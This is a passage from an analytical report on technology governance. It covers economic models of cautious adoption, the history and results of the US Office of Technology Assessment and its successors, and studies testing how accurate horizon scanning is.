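A sector should switch to the new technology when this year's gain exceeds the expected loss. In Acemoglu and Lensman's example, the initial probability of disaster is 20%, half the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back if disaster struck, and the damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The old technology improves by 2% a year and the new one by 2.6%.

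After 20 years without a disaster, switching to the new technology would raise the least harmful sector's output by about 13%. By then, the probability that a disaster is coming has fallen to 8.4%. If one is coming, it has a 5% chance of striking in any given year and, if it strikes, a 50% chance of trapping the sector. The chance that a disaster strikes this year and traps the sector is therefore 8.4% × 5% × 50%, or 0.21%. A trapped sector would produce nothing of net value from then on. It would lose the old technology's future output, which has a present value of 50 times this year's output. The expected loss is about 10.5% of a year's output, less than the 13% gain, so the sector should switch. By the same calculation, the most harmful sector should wait until about year 43.

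If the new technology improves by 3.8% a year instead, full adoption should take almost 60 years. Faster improvement justifies slower adoption here because a better technology would also do more damage if it went wrong, and because a few years' delay sacrifices relatively little when most of the benefits lie far in the future. This holds only where the damage would exceed the benefits; in other sectors, faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

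Gans disagrees with Acemoglu and Lensman mainly because people learn only by doing in his model and only by waiting in theirs. Irreversibility also matters, because information is worth waiting for only if acting without it could do lasting damage. If every sector could switch back, the expected loss in the calculation above would be zero, and each sector should adopt the new technology as soon as it became better than the old one.

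Gans finds that there may again be a reason for caution if laboratory research can reveal harm. According to *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, published in Economic Policy, his argument against slowing AI is weaker if people cannot undo its adoption. Acemoglu and Lensman, in turn, accept that early use in a few sectors might speed up learning. Which model fits better depends on the technology. Scientists can test a chemical on animals before anyone sells it, but it is hard to know whether AI will replace workers until companies use it.

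The order in which sectors adopt a technology also matters. A social media company might profit from AI-generated disinformation that damages democracy, so one of the most harmful uses could come early. Acemoglu and Lensman show that the same tax on every sector would delay adoption without changing this order. A regulator could change the order by keeping the technology out of the sectors where it could do the most harm until it had a longer safety record. Choosing the order across sectors is a form of portfolio governance, but it relies on the detailed knowledge of each sector that specialised regulators tend to have.

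### A limit that changes with the evidence

A regulator may not know how people will learn about a technology, and the company developing it often knows more. In *Robust Technology Regulation*, Andrew Koh and Sivakorn Sanguanmoo, economists at MIT, look for the rule that does best in the worst case. In their model, a company develops a technology step by step and learns privately about its dangers. The company is more eager to continue than society is, for example because it does not bear all the harm.

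Suppose society gains 10 if the technology is safe and loses 20 if it is harmful, while the company gains 10 or loses 5. The company will want to continue if it thinks the chance of safety is above one third, but society should continue only if the chance is above two thirds. A company that puts the chance at one half will therefore continue, although the regulator would stop with the same information.

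Koh and Sanguanmoo call this weak optimism. It is especially dangerous when harms come suddenly, as in a pandemic or a market crash, because every month without harm makes the company a little more confident. They show that a steady tax on development may not prevent it. In the worst case, each step gives the company just enough confidence to take the next, and the losses to society have no upper limit.

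A hard limit on development does prevent this. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend no extra tax on each further step below the limit. The company is keener than society to continue, so any news bad enough to make it stop voluntarily would make society want to stop too. In the example, the company stops when the probability falls below one third, which is already below society's threshold of two thirds. With a tax on each step, the company might stop to save money, so its decision to stop would be weaker evidence that society would want to stop.

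*Technology Speed Limits* extends the idea to cases where people learn both from use and from waiting. The regulator sets a maximum scale for each period and adjusts later limits as evidence arrives. In the worst case, the company knows nothing that the regulator does not, so the regulator can do no better than choose the path of development itself and set the limits along it. If the company knows more, it can choose to go slower. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that society does at least as well on average when the company uses this freedom as when it always goes up to the limit.

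Among the rules with this guarantee, the adjustable limit is also the only one the regulator would have no reason to abandon partway through. If the regulator did have a reason to abandon the rule, a company might push ahead, expecting it to give way.

The regulator needs a measure of scale that companies cannot easily hide, such as the number of users. It also has to estimate how likely the technology is to be harmful, how large the benefits and harms would be at each scale, and how much more it would learn from further use or extra time. It does not need to find out what the company knows or hopes to earn. The guarantee covers uncertainty about the company but not the regulator's own mistakes, so a regulator that badly underestimates the harm will set the limit too high. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open who should set the limits and how to monitor and enforce them.

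### When faster growth lowers the total risk

In these models, forgoing the new technology is safe. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner 2024) instead starts from a world that already has dangerous technologies, such as nuclear weapons. Stopping all progress would not make that world safe, because people would still face the existing danger every year.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) ask how speeding up all technology equally would affect the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, defined as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces human welfare to almost nothing. Faster growth can lower this chance by shortening the time people spend at each dangerous stage before they find solutions. This is why halving the speed of research raised the risk from 9.6% to 18.2% in the earlier example.

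Growth also makes people richer, and richer people are willing to give up more for safety. The yearly risk may therefore rise and then fall. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after a similar one once proposed for inequality. Faster growth makes the safer period arrive sooner.

Whether slowing innovation reduces risk depends on where the risk comes from. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* distinguishes state hazard, which builds up with time spent at a given level of technology, from step hazard, which comes with each advance. If ten advances each carry a 1% chance of disaster, the total risk is 9.6% whether they take ten years or fifty. Bostrom's urn is a model of step hazard, since drawing the balls faster does not change their colours.

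Speed can also create danger, because people who rush make more mistakes. Suppose society needs ten advances to reach safety and the existing risk is 1% a year. At one advance a year, rushing adds another 0.25% a year, and this extra risk quadruples each time the speed doubles.

| Advances per year | Years to reach safety | Risk per year | Total chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20 | 1.06% | 19% |
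| 1 | 10 | 1.25% | 12% |
| 2 | 5 | 2% | 10% |
| 4 | 2.5 | 5% | 12% |

In this example, faster growth makes people both richer and safer up to two advances a year, where the risk is lowest. Beyond that speed, they can have more growth only by accepting more risk. In a later version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest growth rate is typically above zero and "may easily be high". The 2024 version gives two main exceptions in which acceleration raises total risk: when safety policy is very bad, and when speed itself adds enough danger.

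Their result concerns speeding up all fields equally, so it does not count against differential technology development. It also does not establish whether the world is growing more slowly or more quickly than the safest rate.

### What the models leave out

None of these models includes rival governments, although competition between them makes it harder to slow a technology down. Competition also weakens the argument that richer societies become safer. The researcher Carl Shulman objected in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a 2019 forum discussion of Aschenbrenner's original paper, that countries may spend money on dangerous weapons because they fear conquest, however rich they are. Other economists have modelled races between rivals, and some models for pacing AI treat a rival's progress as a limit on how long a country can wait.

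Even without a rival, a government may spend too little on safety. In a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026), the politician Andrew Leigh argued that markets and governments are likely to neglect extinction risk because many of the benefits of preventing extinction go to future generations, who cannot pay or vote, and to people in other countries.

The models also simplify how people value very large losses. Acemoglu and Lensman assume that society is neutral about risk, so a 1% chance of losing everything is as bad as a certain loss of 1%. They cite the economist Charles Jones, who found that the best use of a potentially fatal technology depends heavily on how much people dislike risk. It also depends on whether extra consumption keeps making life much better or its value eventually levels off. When the possible losses are this large, a small change in these assumptions can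 reverse the recommendation.

In Gans's model, neither technology can protect people from the other's harms, so there is no equivalent of a vaccine that makes research on a virus safer. The model therefore leaves out one of the main reasons to care about the order of invention.

Shavell's point about companies that cannot pay for the harm they cause matters most for the largest disasters. Suppose a company worth $1 billion takes a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's expected liability is only $10 million. Insurance or a larger company could reduce the gap but would not remove it. If a disaster killed everyone, nobody would be left to sue, so liability would give the company no reason to prevent it. The harm would also be far beyond the range in which Gans prefers liability to a ban.

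## What have technology assessment offices and similar bodies achieved?

Economic models of regulation assume that a regulator can estimate a technology's benefits and harms. In the 1960s, many members of the US Congress doubted that they could do this independently. Senator Edward Bartlett complained in 1963 that committees often took expert advice on a programme from the same scientists who had designed it and would spend its funding. *The Office of Technology Assessment*, by the Congressional Research Service (CRS), describes how such complaints led Congress to create the office in 1972. Congress wanted "early indications" of a technology's likely good and bad effects. The office began work in January 1974.

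### How the American office worked

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) could start a study only if a committee chair or its board requested one, or if its director chose to after consulting the board. A committee chair could pass on a request from the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members, but ordinary members of Congress could not order studies themselves. The board had six senators and six representatives, half from each party, and its chair alternated between the two chambers. The board appointed the director and set the office's policies.

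Each study by the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) had a team drawn from several disciplines, which consulted outside experts and people with a stake in the result. Amo Houghton, the Republican congressman who chaired OTA's board when it closed, put the number of advisers and workshop participants at several hundred a year, and as many as 1,500 in some years (*In Memoriam*, 1995). One early study, on offshore energy, involved nearly 15,000 people. Fred Wood, a former OTA staff member, accepted that this consultation took a lot of time and could still leave some groups dissatisfied.

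OTA's reports gave Congress several options, with the arguments for and against each, and did not recommend one. Jon Peha, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that many members of Congress do not want experts to tell them what to do. The US National Academies, which also advise the government on science, usually try to agree on a recommendation. Government departments had to give OTA the information it asked for, but the law barred OTA from running laboratories.

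OTA published about 750 documents over its lifetime, only some of which were full assessments. The rest included background papers, case studies and workshop proceedings. It usually had 30 to 60 projects under way and started about 20 new ones a year. Its budget grew from $2 million in 1974 to $21.3 million in 1995. From 1985 Congress capped its permanent staff at 143, so it relied heavily on contractors.

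### What its reports changed

The clearest effect on a law concerned Medicare's coverage of a vaccine. Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older Americans, excluded vaccinations when Congress created it in 1965. In April 1978 OTA began a small study of the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, a common cause of pneumonia. The resulting report, published 17 months later, was a cost-effectiveness analysis, which compares what a treatment costs with the health it produces (OTA, 1979). It focused particularly on whether Medicare should cover the vaccine. Members of Congress referred to the report in debates on coverage, and Medicare began paying for the vaccine in 1981. Some members may have favoured coverage anyway, but in this case they are known to have used the report.

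Early in 1980, a House committee asked OTA to study influenza vaccination as well. OTA's *Cost Effectiveness of Influenza Vaccination* (1981) used a similar computer model, and *Adult Immunization Priorities in the United States* lists it among the studies that found vaccinating older people to be cost-effective. Yet Medicare did not cover influenza vaccine for all its elderly members until 1993. Congress had acted on the pneumococcal study within about two years but took more than a decade to act on the influenza study, so even a good report that a committee has requested can wait years until action is politically possible.

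OTA's work may also have influenced the law on lie detectors, but that link is harder to establish. In 1983 the leaders of a House committee asked OTA to review the evidence, and OTA's *Scientific Validity of Polygraph Testing* (1983) found little scientific support for using the machines to screen employees. Five years later Congress prohibited most private employers from using them. Cross's *Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (1989) estimated that the ban would end 85% of the tests then being given, and attributed the ban to concerns about employees' rights as well as the tests' reliability. Unions and civil liberties groups had opposed the tests for years, so OTA's review was probably one influence among several.

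Houghton also credited OTA with contributing to debates on energy, toxic waste and clean air laws, and wrote that one climate study helped Congress evaluate more than 131 pieces of legislation. But he chaired OTA's board and was writing a tribute in the week it closed, and taking part in a debate is much weaker evidence of achievement than changing its outcome.

Some of OTA's influence was outside Congress. In the 1970s its health staff reported that doctors and officials often had no accessible information on whether treatments worked or were safe, even though adequate methods of finding out existed. *Office of Technology Assessment Health Program* credits these reports with shaping the field of health technology assessment into the 1990s. Many countries now use such assessments to decide which treatments public insurance should pay for. This may have mattered more than any single law, but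 other researchers were building the field too, so OTA's share of the credit is hard to determine.

The most contested study was about "Star Wars", the missile defence programme that President Reagan had proposed in 1983. In a 1984 background paper for OTA, the physicist Ashton Carter, later US defence secretary, doubted that the programme could work. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, accused OTA staff of trying to discredit the programme and of disclosing sensitive information. Experts from the missile defence programme and the Los Alamos weapons laboratory also disputed the paper's technical accuracy. OTA's director asked three analysts to review the paper, and they advised him not to withdraw it. Heritage replied that all three were unsympathetic to missile defence.

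People argued about OTA's Star Wars study for decades. Senator Jesse Helms said in 1988 that OTA had "long ago lost its pretense" of objectivity. Rush Holt, a physicist and former congressman, said in 2016 that the technology clearly would not work as claimed and that OTA had simply reported this. The study did not stop the programme, and the Trump administration has returned to the idea with its planned "Golden Dome". *Technology booms as congressional scrutiny withers* (2026), an article that favours reviving OTA, quotes an observer who thinks OTA's prominent work on Star Wars was part of the reason it got into trouble.

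### Why Congress closed it

Republicans won control of both chambers of Congress in November 1994, promising smaller government, and the Office of Technology Assessment closed on 29 September 1995. Its critics complained mainly that it was slow and biased and that it repeated other agencies' work.

An OTA report could take 18 months or more, partly because of the wide consultation and review. Robert Walker, a Republican who had chaired the House science committee, said that too many arrived well after Congress had made its decision. OTA's supporters replied that its staff also gave briefings and testimony, more than once a week at the busiest times, and that many reports stayed useful for years. For example, OTA reissued its 1975 report on tanker safety and oil spills in 1990, after the Exxon Valdez spilled oil in Alaska. The analysis was still useful 15 years later, but the example also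 supports Walker's point, because a report sought after an accident comes too late to be an early warning. The pneumococcal study took almost as long as the reports critics complained about, but it arrived in time because Congress had not yet decided.

The charge of bias had some basis. Democrats controlled the House throughout OTA's working life until 1995, so they chaired the House committees that could request studies. A book published in 1980 claimed that many reports reflected the interests of Senator Edward Kennedy, a Democrat and one of the board's first members. But the Republicans who supervised the office most closely did not share this view. OTA's *Annual Report to the Congress* (1996) records that every board member, from both parties, publicly defended the office in its last year. They were attached to it, but they had also seen more of its work than its critics had.

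In a report for the Wilson Center, Richard Sclove objected that OTA contributed to the impression that policy analysis can be objective, although choosing which questions to ask and which effects to count requires value judgements. A board with equal numbers from each party does not solve this problem, because both parties may share a blind spot.

The main argument against OTA in the final debate was that it duplicated other agencies' work. Ron Packard, the Republican who managed the spending bill in the House, praised OTA's staff but said that the Congressional Research Service and the General Accounting Office, now the Government Accountability Office (GAO), could do the same work. Senator Daniel Inouye replied that GAO employed auditors and accountants, not scientists. Houghton proposed keeping a smaller version inside the Congressional Research Service for $15 million a year, but the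 final law did not include it.

OTA was also easy to close because few people depended on it. Only 31 members of Congress served on its board in more than 20 years. Kennedy thought that OTA had won the argument on its merits but narrowly lost the political fight. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it, so it could in principle reopen the office by funding it again and appointing a board.

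### The Government Accountability Office takes over

GAO's main job is to check how federal agencies spend money and run their programmes. In 2001 Congress told it to try one technology assessment, with a budget of up to $500,000. The assessment, published in November 2002, examined the use of biometrics such as fingerprints at the border and drew on advice from 35 outside experts.

Progress was slow after that. Congress provided small sums in some years and none in others, and in 2004 a Senate committee told GAO to take on only assessments that the leaders of both chambers supported. GAO published 16 assessments between 2002 and 2019, about one a year, whereas OTA had started about 20 projects a year. The comparison is rough because OTA's projects included shorter papers, but the gap is still strong evidence against Packard's claim, since the agencies that were supposed to be doing the same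 work did very little of it after OTA closed.

In January 2019, with encouragement from Congress, GAO set up a team called Science, Technology Assessment, and Analytics. GAO's *Science and Technology* (2025) reports that the team grew from 49 staff in 2019 to a projected 175 in 2025. It published 32 assessments in its first six years.

GAO kept OTA's practice of offering options. A 2023 assessment of regenerative medicine, which aims to repair or replace damaged tissue, listed 11, including helping small companies reach the federal experts who would regulate their products. But GAO tried to fix the delay people had complained about. Its staff write two-page summaries in about three months and can answer some questions from members of Congress within a day. They also start many assessments themselves instead of waiting for a committee to ask. For example, GAO wrote a 2023 report on fusion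 energy for four committees and eight individual members who had shown interest.

The team also writes papers on future trends. *Fiscal Year 2027 Budget Request* (Brown, 2026) lists neural implants, general-purpose robots and ways of dealing with space debris as the subjects of the second. The list does not show whether such papers pick the right technologies.

It is harder to find laws that the assessments changed. Orice Williams Brown, GAO's acting head, told the Senate in April 2026 that the year's spending bills contained more than 30 provisions based on GAO's work. But the examples she described in detail concerned matters such as health insurance costs, military food and payments to dead people, and she attributed none of them to a technology assessment. This may be because auditors make specific recommendations, which legislators can copy into a bill, while an assessment gives legislators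 a list of choices.

Congress may also be less able to use the advice if its committees lack staff with the time or training to read it. In 2019 the National Academy of Public Administration, an independent body that studies government, reported that the number of committee staff had fallen by 38% between 1981 and 2015. The academy wanted GAO to do more assessments, and also proposed a science adviser's office to help Congress absorb them.

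Congress's technology assessment function is larger in 2026 than at any time since OTA closed, but its position is insecure because no law specifically establishes GAO's assessment team. NSCEB's *Tech FUTURES Act of 2026* (2026), a draft bill from a congressional commission on biotechnology, would give the team a legal basis for ten years and $13.4 million a year. Takano, the Democrat behind earlier attempts to revive OTA, introduced another bill with Republican support in late October. *Another bipartisan push to reboot Congress' tech expertise office is underway* (Will, 2026) reports that this bill would create a Congressional Office of Technology required to answer questions within two weeks, but does not specify any funding.

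The team's future also depends on disputes unrelated to technology. GAO has accused the White House of breaking budget laws, and in May a House committee approved a 25% cut to GAO's funding. Heller's *Legislative Branch bill would hold off on GAO cuts* (2026) reports that a Senate draft from November would raise it by nearly 6%, to $860 million. Even with the Senate's increase, GAO expects to have 10% fewer staff than in late 2024. It has had no permanent head since the last one retired in 2025. Will's *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* (2026) describes a plan for 2027 to 2032 that keeps technology assessment, and GAO published *AI and Cybersecurity* on 20 November. Putting the work inside a big agency has protected it from being cut as a separate item but exposed it to attacks on the agency.

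### European offices and the Danish citizens' panels

According to Houghton, representatives of about a third of the world's countries had visited OTA by 1995, and several European governments had copied or adapted it. The European versions differ mainly in who chooses the questions. In Germany, the parliament's research committee has chosen topics since 1990 for an assessment office run by an outside research institute. In the European Parliament, a panel of members has existed since 1987 and commissions studies from outside experts. The government funds the Dutch Rathenau Instituut, founded in 1986, but the institute sets its own programme and aims to inform public debate as well as parliament.

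Denmark moved furthest from OTA's model. Its Board of Technology invented the consensus conference, in which about 15 citizens with no special knowledge of the subject spend two weekends preparing. They decide what to ask, question experts in public for several days and write a joint report for parliament and the press. This partly answers Sclove's objection, because people outside the expert community make the value judgements openly.

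The first conference, in 1987, dealt with gene technology in industry and farming. The Danish parliament then decided not to fund work on genetically modified animals in its first national biotechnology research programme. OTA's vaccine study changed what a government paid for once a product existed, but the Danish panel influenced which research was done, which is much closer to portfolio governance. It is uncertain how much difference the panel made, because Denmark had already passed a strict law on gene technology in 1986 and its politicians may have been looking for support for a position they already held.

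The Danish board lost its public funding in about 2012, as OTA had before it, and continued as a private foundation. Parliamentary offices in Germany, the Netherlands and the European Parliament survived.

### Bodies meant to act across fields

Assessment offices usually study one subject at a time for one legislature. Some newer bodies try to change how governments handle emerging technologies in general.

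In 2024 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, published a framework for governing emerging technologies before their effects become entrenched. It has five elements. Governments should state the values they want technology to serve, and gather "strategic intelligence", which includes assessment and horizon scanning. They should involve the public and other interested groups early, use regulation that can adapt as evidence arrives, and cooperate with other countries on research and standards. The OECD applied the framework to synthetic biology in 2026. The framework is advice, and governments face no penalty for ignoring it. Its most likely effect is to give officials in different countries a common checklist, and that effect would be hard to detect in any particular law.

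Britain's Regulatory Horizons Council was a small group of independent experts who advised ministers on rules for new technologies. It could not compel a regulator or a minister to act, but the government accepted its 2021 advice on fusion power. The council recommended that fusion power stations stay under the ordinary environmental and workplace safety regulators because they are much less dangerous than conventional nuclear reactors. The Energy Act 2023 confirmed that a fusion plant does not need a nuclear site licence. Ministers already wanted a British fusion industry, so this advice was easy to accept.

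In October 2024 a new government launched the Regulatory Innovation Office inside its science department and gave it the council's work. The office began with four areas: engineering biology, space, AI in healthcare, and autonomous vehicles and drones. It aims to help new products reach the market sooner by persuading regulators to update their rules and work together. The regulators keep their legal powers, and the office cannot approve a product or overrule a refusal. It works across fields, but mostly to speed up innovation. Its job does not include deciding that one of its four areas should wait for another.

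China's rules have much more force. In 2023 the science ministry and nine other government bodies issued trial measures on ethics review, which took effect that December. Researchers need approval from an ethics committee for work on people or laboratory animals, and for other projects that could create ethical risks to health, the environment or public order. Institutions that do sensitive research in the life sciences, medicine or AI have to set up a committee, which can reject projects. Seven kinds of research also need a second review by outside experts. They include creating new species that could seriously affect people or ecosystems, editing the genes of human embryos for basic research, and building algorithms that can mobilise public opinion. People who break the rules face penalties.

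The list of seven covers biology, brain implants and AI, so the Chinese government had to decide which lines of research across several fields were most worrying. The committees, however, judge projects one at a time. They can stop a dangerous experiment, but they do not compare it with other uses of the money or ask whether a defence should be developed first. A committee at the institution that wants to do the research also usually carries out the first review, and its members may be reluctant to block their colleagues.

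### How they do on the four tests

Coverage is the strongest point of the general assessment offices. OTA was not limited by a legal definition of a product, and it studied subjects as different as police body armour and nuclear waste. However, a Wilson Center report, summarised by CRS, found that OTA had failed to identify social effects that arise when apparently unrelated technologies interact. It also criticised OTA for not explaining how one technology can lead to a chain of others. This is a serious weakness for portfolio governance, which depends on understanding such links as well as covering many fields.

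Advice had a real but uneven effect. With Medicare's pneumococcal vaccine, Denmark's biotechnology programme and Britain's fusion law, politicians were about to make a specific decision and many of them were ready to hear the advice. The influenza study also addressed a specific upcoming decision, but more than a decade passed before it had an effect. On missile defence, the advice went against a president's favourite project, and its main visible effect was to make enemies for OTA. China's measures can bind researchers whether or not they agree, but committees' legal power to reject projects doesn't show that they use it.

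These bodies often finished their analyses before politicians acted. OTA completed its influenza analysis 12 years before Medicare covered the vaccine. GAO's shorter reports should help when Congress needs an answer quickly, but not when it already has the answer and does not act.

**Lost or delayed benefits** are small when a body only gives advice, because anyone can ignore it. They grow when a legislature or committee uses the advice to stop something. Denmark gave up any discoveries its own scientists might have made by working on modified animals, and nobody can measure that loss. In China every project covered by the rules has to wait for a review, including the many that turn out to be harmless. A committee may also get more blame for approving a harmful project than for rejecting a useful one, which gives it a reason to be too cautious about unusual research.

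## How well does horizon scanning predict which technologies will matter?

An assessment office can study only a few technologies a year, and it usually chooses them by horizon scanning. People who run scans seldom go back to check their old lists, but researchers have tested predictions in conservation, health care and military technology. The share of predictions that came true ranges from about one in seven to about three in four, largely because the researchers counted different things as success.

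### How a scan works

Scanners start by collecting "weak signals", which are early signs of change with several possible interpretations. Garnett, Lickorish and colleagues (2016), in *Integrating horizon scanning and strategic risk prioritisation*, give the example of a report that H1N1 influenza had turned up in marine mammals. Some scanners search the web and others ask experts. Both methods produce far more signals than anyone can study, and most of the work is cutting down the list.

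The organisers of the annual scan for wildlife conservation, which began in 2009, publish their method in unusual detail. In *A horizon scan of biological conservation issues for 2026*, Sutherland, Butchart and colleagues describe how 26 scientists, practitioners and policymakers consulted about 700 people. Each participant then proposed two to five topics that were little known but might affect wildlife within five to ten years, which produced 96 topics in total. The organisers removed six about current funding politics and merged some duplicates, leaving 88.

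Each participant privately scored all 88 topics from 1 to 1,000 for novelty and likely impact. The organisers sent out the list in three different orders so that the same topics would not always get less attention from tired scorers. They also converted the scores to ranks so that generous scorers would not have more influence than strict ones.

Each participant looked into four or five topics that somebody else had proposed. The group then discussed 35 topics at a workshop in September 2025 and scored each one again, and the 15 with the best median ranks made the final list. This is a version of the Delphi technique, in which experts judge independently, hear each other's reasons and then judge again.

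The final 15 issues included weight-loss drugs, which might free up farmland by changing what people eat, and the fibre-optic cable that military drones leave behind in Ukraine. The list is not a ranking of the most important issues, because the organisers treated a topic as too well known if more than 55% of participants had heard of it. They left out the record cuts to science funding partly because people were already discussing them widely.

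### The first conservation scan, ten years later

Sutherland, Fleishman and colleagues (2019), in *Ten years on*, used scientific papers and news coverage to check what had become of the 15 topics from the 2009 scan. Five, including microplastic pollution and synthetic meat, seemed to have had wide effects. Six had moderate effects, one had little effect and three had not emerged. Eleven of the 15 therefore had at least a moderate effect, a good result for topics that few conservationists knew about in 2009.

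But the review covered only the topics that made the list. If the topics rejected in 2009 did just as well, the scoring and discussion did not improve the selection. The organisers could test this for the 2026 scan by checking in 2036 what happened to the rejected topics as well as the 15 selected.

News coverage is also a rough measure of effect. Synthetic meat, for example, has had much news coverage but few customers. Vague topics make a generous verdict even more likely. The 2016 scan listed "artificial superintelligence", which the 2026 authors say has developed rapidly, but their examples are ordinary AI systems that identify species and analyse sound recordings.

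### One right warning in seven

The best test of a scan comes from health care. Britain's National Horizon Scanning Centre warned the health service about new treatments and devices likely to have a large impact. Simpson, Hyde and colleagues (2004), in *Assessing the accuracy of forecasting*, evaluated its predictions the way doctors evaluate a diagnostic test. Three to five years after each prediction, they asked experts how much impact the technology had had.

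The centre had flagged 71% of the technologies that turned out to matter (its sensitivity) and had correctly passed over 73% of those that did not (its specificity). Yet only 14% of the technologies it flagged turned out to matter. These figures are consistent with each other because important technologies were rare. They imply that only about six in every 100 mattered, so for 100 technologies the results look roughly like this:

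| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mattered | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Did not matter | 25 | 69 | 94 |
| Total | 29 | 71 | 100 |

The centre wrongly flagged only about a quarter of the unimportant technologies, but there were so many of them that false alarms outnumbered correct warnings by about six to one. A forecaster who predicted that none of the technologies would matter would have been right 94% of the time, compared with 73% for the centre, but would have missed every important one.

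The centre's warnings were informative, since a flagged technology had a 14% chance of mattering, compared with 6% for one picked at random. Its decisions not to flag a technology were more reliable, as about 98% of the technologies it passed over proved unimportant. An official with little time could have ignored those fairly safely.

The sample was small. The 95% confidence interval for sensitivity, a range that allows for chance, runs from 36% to 92%, as one would expect if only seven technologies in the study had mattered and the centre had flagged five of them. The interval for the share of warnings that were correct runs from 6% to 30%, so even at the top of that range most warnings would have been false alarms.

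The share of correct warnings also depends on how many of the scanned technologies turn out to matter. If 30 of the 100 technologies had mattered, a centre with the same skill would have flagged 21 of them along with 19 others, and more than half its warnings would have been right. This is one reason nobody can conclude from 11 successes in 15 that conservationists are better at scanning than health experts.

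### Watching, funding and banning

Whether one correct warning in seven is good enough depends on what a government does with the warnings. If an official spends a week looking into each of the 29 flagged technologies, 25 of those weeks are wasted, but the official finds four of the six technologies that matter, often early enough to plan for them. For a health service facing expensive new treatments, that is a good use of the time.

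Banning all 29, by contrast, would deprive the public of the benefits of every technology banned by mistake. Even if all four important technologies were harmful, the bans would be worthwhile only if the benefit of stopping a harmful technology were more than six times the damage from a mistaken ban. The case for banning them all is weaker still, because the experts in the health study judged how much impact a technology had, and a large impact can be good. Some of the four were probably treatments that patients needed.

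Early restriction can be justified when the possible harm is enormous. The 2026 conservation list includes mirror life, meaning cells whose molecules are mirror images of natural ones. Such cells might evade the immune system and existing drugs, although nobody has yet made the working parts a mirror cell would need. If the harm could be catastrophic, even a chance much smaller than one in seven might justify a pause. However, the case for a pause would rest on what biologists know about immunity, and mirror life's place on the list would add little to it.

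Further study costs less than a ban and improves later decisions. If a second review were as accurate as the British centre's and made its mistakes independently, a technology that both flagged would have about a 31% chance of mattering. Real reviewers tend to read the same papers, so the improvement would probably be smaller. An OECD primer on emerging technologies, summarised in SwissCore's *Governance of Emerging Technologies*, lists scanning as one of five tools, alongside strategic foresight, text mining, technology assessment by experts, and technology assessment by the public. Scanning makes most sense as a first step, to help an office choose what to assess.

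### Forecasts of military technology

Kott and Perconti (2018), in *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon*, reported much higher accuracy. Both held senior posts at the US Army Research Laboratory. They collected 81 predictions about ground warfare in 2020 from five sources published between 1991 and 2000, including a novel by an army intelligence officer. One prediction was that swarms of armed drones would be able to destroy many targets on the ground.

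Ten senior army scientists scored the statements from 0 (not true at all) to 1 (entirely true). Between four and ten of them assessed each statement, using only public information. When they disagreed, Kott and Perconti took the prevailing view and gave extra weight to those who knew the field best. The average score was 0.76.

Kott and Perconti counted a forecast as true if the technology had passed its final tests, was on sale or was in use anywhere in the world, even experimentally. By this standard, a weapon that no army wanted could count as a complete success. The health study used a much harder standard, which was whether the technology had mattered. Kott and Perconti also rewrote cautious predictions, such as that something might be possible if research went well, as plain statements that it would exist by 2020.

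*Information technologies were easier to predict than physical ones.* Forecasts about sensors, cyber warfare and command systems averaged 0.87, while those about weapons, armour and vehicles averaged 0.65. A gap this large would be unlikely to arise by chance. Kott and Perconti also cite a review of forecasts made in 1967 for the year 2000, which found that about 80% of those on computers and communications were correct, compared with less than half of the rest. Computers were already getting steadily cheaper and better in 1967, so forecasters had a trend to follow. But it is much easier to predict that cheap computers will arrive than what people will do with them, and a government needs to know both to decide whether to speed a technology up or slow it down.

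Dates are even harder to predict. Fye (2013) counted a forecast as correct only if the event happened close to the predicted year, so a technology predicted for 20 years ahead had to arrive between years 14 and 26. By this standard, 38% to 39% of forecasts up to ten years ahead succeeded, but only 14% of longer-range ones did. Expert judgement best predicted whether something would happen, and quantitative methods best predicted when.

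Differential technology development depends on a defence arriving before the danger, but forecasters usually get arrival dates wrong. A planner may correctly predict that a technique for making a virus and a vaccine against that virus will both exist in 20 years, yet not know which will come first. Speeding up the vaccine makes sense either way, but a decision to delay the technique until the vaccine is ready depends on predicting when that will be.

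### Why the scores may mislead

In all three fields, the judges were close to the work they assessed. The conservation scan's organisers reviewed their own list. The health study came from the University of Birmingham, which also housed the scanning centre. Army scientists judged whether predictions about the army's future had come true, and people who have spent decades developing a technology may be inclined to think it works. Assessors with no stake in the field would help, but they might know too little to judge.

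A warning can also change how widely a technology is used. Simpson and colleagues point out that the British centre existed partly to help control how new technologies spread. If hospitals acted on a warning about an expensive device and bought few, the experts would later have seen little impact and the warning would have counted as a false alarm. The true share of useful warnings could therefore be higher than 14%, or lower if appearing on the list made doctors keener to try a technology.

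The 2016 conservation scan warned that melting ice could open the central Arctic Ocean to unregulated fishing. In 2021 an agreement between nine countries and the European Union took effect that bars such fishing for at least 16 years. Sutherland and colleagues say nobody can determine whether a scan affected what happened to a topic. To find out, scanners would have to keep a random selection of warnings secret and compare what happened to those topics with what happened to the published ones, which would be hard to defend if one of the secret warnings proved right.

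Mongabay's *15 forces that could reshape conservation in the next 10 years* (2025) argues that scanning should improve preparedness rather than accuracy. That is a reasonable aim, but a government that spends money preparing for the wrong developments has less to spend on the right ones.

None of these studies shows how many important technologies the scanners missed. The British centre's 71% covers only technologies it had made predictions about. Kott and Perconti call the lack of data on missed technologies a profound limitation of their study, since an army that fails to foresee a weapon may first encounter it when an enemy uses it. Researchers could count the misses by listing the technologies that matter today and searching old scans for them. They would probably find gaps that reflect who took part. In the 2026 conservation scan, the organisers put the share of people consulted from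 outside Europe, the US, Canada, Australia, New Zealand and Japan at only "more than 10%".

### Do officials use the scans?

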